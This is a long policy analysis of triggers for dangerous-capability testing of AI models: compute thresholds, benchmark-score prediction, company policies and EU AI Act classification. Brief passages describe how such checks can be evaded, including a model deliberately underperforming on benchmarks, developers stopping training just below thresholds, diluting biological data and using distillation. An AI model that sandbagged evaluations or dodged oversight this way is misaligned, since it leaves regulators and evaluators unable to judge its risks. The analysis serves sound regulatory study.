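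For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama-3 8B has about a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, because it trained on far more text. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama-3 8B. The gap in compute is still large, and Cohere attributes such gaps to cleaner data, better architectures and improvements after the main training run.

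These gains compound. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If the factor is r, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

| Yearly improvement | Compute for the same capability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
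| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Two years after a model is trained with compute exactly at the threshold, a developer could match it with between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 may be an example. DeepSeek reported that it performed comparably to leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

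Supporters of thresholds reply that the companies with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms. A new dangerous capability should therefore appear first in a very large model, which evaluators will test, and only later in smaller ones. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should fall no faster than the compute needed to reach a given capability. It could fall more slowly if defences improve, since a capability that was dangerous in 2024 may then be less dangerous in 2026.

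The reply is reasonable for the first appearance of a capability, and Transformer claims no more than that. It applies much less to the capability's later spread to small models. By then evaluators will know what to look for, but a compute threshold won't help them find which small models have it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill without repeating its training. For a student with 30 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, however large the teacher is.

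One reply is to count the compute that the teacher used to write the training data, as a recital to the AI Act suggests. This makes less difference than one might expect. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because there is no backward pass. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote one trillion of the student's tokens, the extra compute would be

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP,

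and the total would still be only 1.7 × 10²⁴. The student would cross the line only if the rule also counted the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into training the teacher.

If a student model's teacher was large enough, the teacher has already been evaluated. A student rarely surpasses its teacher across the board, so a clean result for the teacher gives some reassurance about the student. If the teacher proved dangerous, that is a reason to test its students at any level of compute. But regulators can use this only if they know which model was the teacher, and a developer who copied a competitor's model without permission has good reason not to tell them.

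The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already seems to leave out some capable small models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less compute than that to train.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and this has traditionally taken nearly all the compute. They then fine-tune the model and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

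In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. It would also be impractical to measure again every time someone adjusted a model. They accepted, however, that later changes can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so they suggested that regulators could set the threshold roughly ten times lower as a safety margin. By the 5- to 20-fold estimate, a regulator worried about models pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have to start testing at between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

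A rule that counts only pre-training compute can miss large gains in capability from later training. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further. On the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported a score of 39% for V3 and 80% for R1. The rule would give both models the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all training compute would help only if the later stages used a lot of it. Even if they had added 14%, the total would have risen to just 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

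OpenAI's GPT-5 is a harder example because it concerns the most capable models. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier, because OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further after pre-training. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again with low precision. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered both models, but a threshold just below GPT-4.5's compute could have covered the weaker model and left out the stronger one. A rule that covered only models trained with more compute than any earlier model would also have left out GPT-5.

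Transformer recommended setting a training-compute threshold between the amount used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. This works if each generation of models uses more compute than the last. But if a developer can build a stronger model with less compute, finding nothing dangerous at one level of compute no longer shows that every model below that level is safe.

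Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of growth in pre-training, and GPT-5 is consistent with that. A twofold or threefold difference in compute between neighbouring models is compatible with a strong relationship between compute and capability over a thousandfold range. But GPT-5 does show that regulators should set the threshold well below the level of compute that worries them.

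### Computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it gets more computation when someone uses it, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that existing thresholds don't account for this. He suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation to answer. His figures are illustrative, but AISI found that the best models could handle cyber tasks several times as long with a twentyfold larger token budget, which shows that the effect can be large.

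Regulators can't solve this by adding the computation during use to the training total. At two operations per active parameter, 50 million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 take roughly

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is about a millionth of what its training took. The amount could decide whether an attack succeeds and would still be invisible in the total. A developer also can't know in advance how much computation each user will buy.

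The best answer is to separate choosing which models to test from deciding how to test them. Once evaluators have selected a model, they can give it as large a computing budget as a determined attacker would. Heim and Koessler also note that some enhancements work better on larger models, in which case extra computation would leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged. If so, training compute remains useful for deciding which models to test first, although the amount at which models become dangerous will fall as methods for using them improve. Ansari similarly regards thresholds as useful for pre-screening models, and as necessary but not sufficient. He would add controls on use, such as monitoring by the companies that run the models. These controls are much less effective when people run an open-weight model on their own machines.

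### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and 22 others that might reach that level. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Nine of the 33 estimates are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Only two models with numerical estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

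Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the higher threshold by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. Its central projection rises to 235 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028. Both projections depend on continued growth in AI spending and start from Epoch AI's data on notable models, which are those that set records, attract many citations or otherwise stand out.

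The true workload could be larger, because Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model. They share one pre-training run, but evaluators would want to test them separately. Coverage of smaller models is also incomplete. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. An institute that had to fully evaluate every model above 10²⁵ FLOP would soon fall behind if it worked at AISI's pace of about 30 systems in two years.

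### Moving or replacing the line

A regulator can keep the testing workload manageable by raising the compute threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. This would cut the 33 models on Epoch AI's list to two, plus any of the eight without a compute estimate that turn out to be large enough. Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4.5 would be excluded. The change makes sense if evaluators have thoroughly tested models between the old and new thresholds and found little danger, since Heim and Koessler expect such knowledge to raise the threshold. If the only reason is that there are too many models to test, raising it means accepting more missed models.

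The threshold could instead be lowered on a schedule. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would keep pace with a moderate estimate of algorithmic progress. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3. But the regulated group would grow rapidly, both because the threshold falls and because more developers can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in which better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller models become dangerous, and also a reason to raise it, because more small developers come within its reach.

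A regulator could avoid choosing a new number each year by using a relative threshold, such as covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six of the 25 models that have a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list would be above it. The testing workload would also stay fairly steady. Epoch AI's central projection is that 11 notable models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest by 2030, compared with the 235 above 10²⁶ FLOP. But one company's enormous training run would exempt all its competitors from testing, even though their models had not become any safer. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants early warning of new capabilities and has some other way to deal with old ones as they spread.

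Effective compute is meant to correct for algorithmic progress. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using methods four times as efficient as the older ones, the model's effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some companies use multiples of effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test again.

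The factor of four is hard to find. Someone has to train the model, measure its performance and compare it with a reference, so the figure isn't available before training. It also depends on which measure of performance they choose. Heim and Koessler note that loss is easy to measure but a poor guide to real-world effects, while benchmark scores are a better guide but easier to manipulate. Regulators would also need commercially sensitive information about the developer's methods. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, though they think it works well inside companies.

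None of these fixes would reliably select a model like R1, whose gains came mostly after pre-training. A rule could combine compute with another trigger. Some versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered models with similar capabilities to those above the compute threshold. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge", since someone still has to judge which models are similar. But it directly addresses the models that a compute threshold misses, wherever the threshold is set.

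### Biological models

The arguments for a compute threshold are much weaker for specialised biological models, which learn from sequences of DNA, RNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Such a model might help an expert design a more harmful virus or toxin, yet it takes far less compute to train than a chatbot. Epoch AI found no biological model at 10²⁵ FLOP or above. The 2023 American order therefore set a lower threshold for these models. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. By July 2024, one model appeared to have crossed the lower threshold, according to Heim and Koessler.

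Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. They distinguish narrow tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, from large language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. Researchers know little about how either kind improves with compute, and for the narrow tools, data quality matters much more. These tools also use about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000, which an ordinary university laboratory could afford.

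The word "primarily" caused a further problem. Cohere points out that a developer could avoid the classification by adding enough other text to lower the share of biological data, which would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. The model could still have learned from every dangerous sequence in the original data set.

The contents of a model's training data can matter more than the amount of compute. The largest version of Evo 2, a 2025 model from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, 22 times the threshold in the American order. But its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses.

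Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well this precaution works. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, though only slightly better than chance. The recovered ability was modest, and predicting sequences is far short of designing a working virus. Still, the experiment suggests that evaluators should test fine-tuned versions of biological models as well as the originals, even though fine-tuning uses too little compute to cross any plausible threshold.

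Other researchers have begun to rank these tools without relying on compute. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, grades dozens of them by how much their capabilities could help with misuse and how easily someone could obtain and use them. A trigger like this might cover any model, whatever its size, that designs or modifies viruses or was trained on sequences from viruses dangerous to people. It would apply to some very small laboratories, so the first test would have to be cheap.

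## Benchmark scores and forecasts as early signs

A compute threshold treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as nearly the same model, but benchmark scores would distinguish them because R1 is far better at competition mathematics. Scores are available later than compute figures because they require at least a partly trained model, but a standard benchmark costs far less to run than a full evaluation. A trigger based on benchmarks depends on the assumption that the models with the highest scores on ordinary tasks are also the most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

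### How a few scores predict the rest

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, correlate strongly with scores in competition mathematics. If performance on hazardous tasks follows the same pattern, scores from a few inexpensive benchmarks should give a rough idea of how a model would do on those tasks.

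In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this pattern to develop a prediction method called observational scaling laws. The method uses models that other people have already trained and scored, whereas researchers fitting an ordinary scaling law train a series of models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues reduced a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability, then fitted a separate formula to predict performance on each more complex task from those measures.

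Their method needs scores on the same set of benchmarks for every model, but developers seldom all report the same ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, present BenchPress, a program that estimates missing scores from whichever ones are available. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026, and found only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23%).

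The program first converts each percentage score s into log(s ÷ (100 − s)), known as its logit. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where models bunch together, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to about 68%. It then puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and estimates

score = overall average + model's general strength + benchmark's general easiness + correction,

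where the correction allows for a model that is unusually good or bad at a particular kind of task. Finally, it converts the result back into a percentage.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model capture most of the pattern in benchmark scores. One measures general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tend to rise with it. The other separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at web research and competition mathematics. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two such numbers explained more than 90% of the variation between models. But those parts were small. The part with the most benchmarks covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two numbers can explain much of the variation among any six models. The researchers got better evidence by hiding some scores and predicting them from the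 rest. Two numbers predicted the hidden scores better than one did, and using more than two made the predictions worse.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predict the same scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 points with them, possibly because it had memorized some published results.

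Choosing a model for testing is harder because the model is new. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each one only models released before it and a few of its own scores chosen at random.

| Known scores for the new model | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The improvement is partly an effect of the calculation, which counts each known score as a prediction with no error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average. If ten of a model's 31 scores are known, ten errors are automatically zero, so the median, the 16th smallest error, is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors. It therefore measures the better predictions rather than typical ones. The same problem affects the median error of 3.93 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report from five selected benchmarks, which included graduate-level science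 questions, competitive programming and visual puzzles. They also chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they advise repeating the selection whenever the data change.

An error of about five points is small enough for a rough ranking. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time. The error matters more near a threshold. Suppose a score of 50 triggers testing, and BenchPress predicts 45 from five known scores. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the true score has roughly a one-in-four chance of being above 50. An evaluator who wanted to miss few models would have to set the trigger well below the score that causes concern.

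At least one of the 133 benchmarks, CyberGym, involves a hazardous task: finding and exploiting security flaws in software. BenchPress can therefore be applied to such a task, but its overall error doesn't show how accurately it predicts CyberGym scores. A CyberGym score is also much less than a full evaluation of whether a model could carry out an attack.

Predictions of dangerous capabilities will probably be less accurate than average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that accuracy fell when a benchmark had few recorded scores or no other benchmark that closely tracked it. Developers publish few comparable results on dangerous tasks, so there is less data to predict from. Accuracy also fell for models that did not closely resemble any other in the table, and the typical error varied about fortyfold between models. A model with a new and unexpected capability is likely to be among the hardest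 to predict.

### Predicting uplift from cheap scores

Uplift studies are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the uplift ratio U from benchmark scores with a formula of the form

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ.

Each BM is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that shows how much uplift changes with that score. Researchers would estimate the weights from older models that have both benchmark scores and uplift results. For a new version of a model, they would run only the benchmarks. They would reserve human trials for occasional checks and for models whose estimated uplift exceeded a level set in advance.

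Vaccaro and colleagues would use different benchmarks for each danger. For biological weapons, their formula might combine biology examinations with a test of how reliably the model follows instructions, while for cyberattacks it might combine tests of general coding and of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. They present this as a first step and do not fit the formula to any data.

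To fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, researchers would need uplift results for many models, from weak to strong, on the same task and with similar participants. Few such results exist. Of the nine studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one has public data. The longest series on a single task comes from Anthropic, which measured uplift in reconstructing a virus and reported ratios of 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Three results are too few, because a formula with three benchmarks can match them exactly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift.

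The existing results are also imprecise. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but its report on the next generation of models gave 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. That difference is almost as large as the one between the weakest and strongest models in the virus series. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had far more participants, but they could use models from three companies, so the trial yields one result for a mixture of models. A formula like this one also can't be fitted to the infinite ratios that arise when nobody succeeds without AI.

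A model should get a human trial if the top of its plausible range reaches the limit, even if the best estimate is below it. If the limit were 2 and the formula gave 1.6, with a range from 1 to 2.5, skipping the trial would be hard to justify. With today's data, the ranges would probably be so wide that almost every leading model would need a trial anyway. The formula could become useful if several developers used the same task for years and published the results.

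Even good data might not give a single score for how dangerous a model is. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions. It measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers, and how usable any harmful answers were. Correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, while the usability of harmful answers varied by about nine points on a 100-point scale.

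A trigger based on knowledge alone would therefore have flagged more and more models without selecting those that gave the most usable answers. However, Jin and colleagues tested only 12 models, all with safeguards in place. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually try to get past safeguards, and the measures might agree better under those conditions.

### Triggers that developers have written

Some companies already use benchmark scores to decide when dangerous-capability testing must begin. The clearest case is Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the main parts of Magic's AGI Readiness Policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves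 running, and potentially biological weapons.

Magic's policy sets a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems. If a model scores above this at the end of a training run, Magic must "incorporate a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" into its policy before it develops such models much further or releases them to the public. If adequate evaluations are not ready when a model passes the threshold, Magic must halt further development until they are.

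Once a model passes 50%, Magic must have a testing system, but the clause does not expressly require Magic to test that model. A separate commitment requires testing only before Magic publicly releases a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance. Whether Magic must test a model above 50% but behind the frontier would depend largely on the rules it then wrote. The threshold is also inexact, because LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time and the clause does not name a version. A model could score above 50% on one set of problems and below 50% on a harder one.

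The policy still appears to be in force. METR listed it among 12 published policies in December 2025, and Superfresh AI (2026), a website that reviews AI products, found a link to it on Magic's homepage on 15 June 2026. A working link is weak evidence because Magic could have changed the threshold without removing the link.

Coding ability is a sensible indicator of a model's potential for cyberattacks and automated AI research, which both depend on writing software. It is a weaker indicator for biological weapons. A company that makes only programming models may lose little by relying on coding ability, but a regulator could not use the same trigger for every developer.

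G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, compares models instead of using a fixed score. If its model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Otherwise it tests further. Anderljung and colleagues considered a similar comparison with a cleared model, but G42 compares measured scores rather than predicting the new model's performance from its ingredients. However, a model can have a lower average score and still be better at one dangerous task. The method also requires testing both models under the same conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

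METR has written a template for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. It combines a limit on general capability with low-cost tests for specific hazards. A developer moves on to more thorough evaluations once its models no longer meet METR's definition of "pre-frontier".

Each of the two checks in the METR template catches some models that the other would miss. The general limit catches a strong model even if nobody has thought to test for its particular dangers, and the hazard tests catch a specialised model whose average score is unremarkable.

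### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, so contamination mostly causes false alarms. It can also cause misses. After many false alarms, evaluators may raise the threshold or stop taking it seriously. In a comparison like G42's, contamination that inflates the cleared model's score would make the new model look weaker than it is.

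A developer can also lower its model's scores. If passing a threshold brings expensive duties, the developer could leave the relevant material out of training, or stop training just before the model reaches the threshold. Keeping a benchmark secret makes contamination less likely, but it does not stop a model from deliberately underperforming.

Saturation occurs when most models score near the maximum on a benchmark. With a fixed threshold such as Magic's, every new model eventually passes and has to meet the stricter rules, which adds work but doesn't let any model slip through. Saturation is more dangerous when the trigger compares one model's score with another's. If one model scores 97% and another 96%, the gap may come from chance or from errors in the answer key, and the model with the lower score could be far more capable on problems harder than any in the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos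 note that randomness in a model's answers alone can move a score by one to three points.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in 2026, is a hard case for rules based on general scores. Commentators described its general capability score as close to the existing trend, but AISI found its cyber performance well above trend. Whether such a rule would have flagged the model depends on how the rule was written.

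A rule that selected every model above a fixed level, or among the strongest of its day, would have selected Mythos Preview, because a model on a rising trend is still near the top. A rule that selected only models with a surprising jump in general capability would probably have missed it. A rule that estimated cyber ability from the general score might also have missed it, because the estimate would have been too low by roughly the amount that made the model unusual. BenchPress has the same weakness in principle. It learns from models whose cyber skills rose more or less in step with their other skills, so it has little basis for predicting the first model that departs from this pattern.

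A trigger specific to cyber capabilities would have required a test that earlier models had taken but not mastered, so that evaluators could see a trend and any departure from it. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network was such a test, and a trigger set at an average of 20 completed steps would have separated Mythos Preview from the next best model.

The test would also have needed a large computing budget and several attempts. If Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30%, as in AISI's runs, the chance of no success in n attempts is 0.7ⁿ, which is 70% for one attempt, 34% for three and 3% for ten. A trigger based on finishing the attack would therefore have needed about ten long runs, while one based on the average number of steps could have worked with fewer. Either test would cost more to run than an ordinary benchmark, but much less than a study with human participants.

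### Whether sudden gains are predictable

Benchmark triggers give useful warning only if capabilities grow gradually enough to notice. Researchers have reported many emergent abilities, where smaller models fail at a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. If dangerous skills appear this way, a low score today is poor evidence about the next model.

Critics reply that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The probability of finishing is p³².

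| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

As the success rate per step rises steadily, the chance of finishing an attack stays near zero and then climbs fast. Recording completed steps would therefore warn evaluators of an ability that would seem to appear suddenly if they recorded only completed attacks. AISI's results show a similar pattern. Mythos Preview completed an average of only six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, yet it was the first model to finish.

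*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a web summary of a report on AI safety, agrees with the critics that most emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement, and describes large jumps in broad benchmarks as rare. This is somewhat reassuring about general capability, but Mythos Preview shows that a broad score can stay near its trend while one dangerous skill improves faster than that trend.

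The critics' argument is also less relevant to harm than to forecasting. An attacker gains little from half an attack, so the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that corresponds to harm, and by that measure the jump is real. Evaluators can still apply the argument by scoring partial progress and using that score to trigger dangerous-capability testing. This works only when they know the steps in advance, and it would give no warning of a model that found a shorter route.

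### Forecasts as triggers

A forecast can prompt testing before any benchmark score has crossed a threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to define tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one that their models have not reached. It also calls for them to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. A framework document from METR (2025) accordingly has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

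The simplest forecast extends a trend. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a given level is

months = d × log₂(level ÷ current value).

Suppose a company's best model can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours, and the next tier begins at 32 hours. Reaching that tier requires the task length to double three times. If it doubles every four months, the company's models would get there in a year. They would take nine months if it doubles every three months, and 21 months if it doubles every seven. A cautious company would have its tests ready within nine months. Even then, a model one doubling ahead of the trend would arrive three or four months sooner than expected.

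There is little evidence on such forecasts, and they can be too high or too low. Most experts who made predictions about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help novices, while extending the earlier cyber trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models, they did significantly better with data from the middle third than from the oldest. Progress that is smooth in relation to computing power can still be uneven over time, because companies may suddenly increase their spending or hold a model back.

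A forecast date is a weak way to choose between models because it indicates roughly when some model will pass a tier, but not which one. The company also makes the forecast itself, and an optimistic date could excuse it from preparing. According to METR, the code also requires signatories to carry out lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a full risk assessment before they put it on the market. The forecast is more useful for deciding when to build the next set of tests, since building them can take longer than the gap between two models.

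## Legal presumptions and official designation

A law can turn an indicator into a duty to test in two ways. Legislators can write a rule that applies automatically to any model that meets a stated condition, such as exceeding a certain amount of training compute. They can also let an authority decide which individual models the rule covers, which is called designation.

An automatic rule is predictable and applies without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. But it misses any danger that the fact triggering the rule doesn't indicate. An authority that decides case by case can use everything it knows about a model, but it has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its reasons. That work delayed chemical testing in the United States for decades. The EU AI Act combines a rule with designation. California uses a rule, while the US federal government has set up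 a form of designation based on a secret test.

### How the EU AI Act classifies models

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists the provider's main duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity. Classifying a model this way therefore triggers testing, although the provider does most of the testing itself.

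Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools such as benchmarks. The European Commission describes these as matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission had to measure them first, it would need test results to decide which providers must test. The Act avoids this by presuming that any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

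This standard compares models with one another and does not refer to any particular danger. Suppose the leading models gain the ability to help novices make a virus, and a weaker model gains the same ability two years later. The leading models may be far more advanced by then, so the weaker model would not match them, even though it could do the same harm. The definition is therefore better suited to identifying the first models with a dangerous capability than later models that acquire it.

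The threshold also applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test is whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions, depending on the range of tasks the model can do. Evo 2, the biological model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, passes the compute part of this test, but it generates DNA sequences instead of language. It probably falls outside the rules, as would a larger version that generated only DNA.

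Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are also exempt. Other internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when the use is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A company that kept a powerful model for its own engineers might therefore have no duty to evaluate it, or could at least argue that it had none.

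### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after it learns that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they begin a large pre-training run. A company that decides on a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP must therefore report it within two weeks, perhaps months before there is a model to test.

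Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before its final pre-training begins. They recommend an initial notice once the developer has allocated the computing power, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. The initial notice contains little information about risk, but it gives the regulator time to assign staff and prepare its tests.

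Providers choose their own method of estimating compute. If they train on text generated by another model, they must include the compute used to generate it, unless the text is publicly accessible. They don't have to include the compute used to train the other model, so distillation remains a way to build a capable model far below the threshold.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but Article 52 treats successful rebuttals as exceptional. Safeguards generally don't help the provider's case, because a model that refuses harmful requests still has the underlying abilities. The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its arguments, so it can't postpone testing just by filing an objection.

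This arrangement reverses the burden that American chemical law placed on the EPA. The company that wants an exemption must supply the evidence, so the regulator does not have to find it for each product. The company also knows its model best. The best evidence about capability comes after training, but the notification is due earlier. The Commission can consider later information and set conditions for a reassessment. It will also need to check the company's test results, since a company seeking an exemption has little incentive to get the best performance out of its model.

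Rebuttal corrects a mistake only when the provider wants it corrected. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold has good reason to contest the presumption. But the provider of a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone and gains nothing by volunteering, so the Commission has to find such models itself.

### Designation by the Commission

Article 51 lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel that advises it. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

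Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- what the model takes in and produces, with biological sequences as one example;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users.

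The Commission can establish most of these facts without a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it doesn't have to prove in advance what the evaluation is meant to measure. The mention of biological sequences helps only if the model is also general-purpose.

The reach criterion is the closest thing in AI law to the tonnage bands for chemicals. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This gives the Commission a strong reason to classify the model, though classification isn't automatic. The criterion works poorly for open-weight models, because people who download and run one need not register with the provider.

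DeepSeek-R1's pre-training used about a third of the threshold compute, so the presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission could still designate the model based on its benchmark results and wide use. To designate every such model, the Commission would have to follow new releases closely, including those from companies that have never contacted it.

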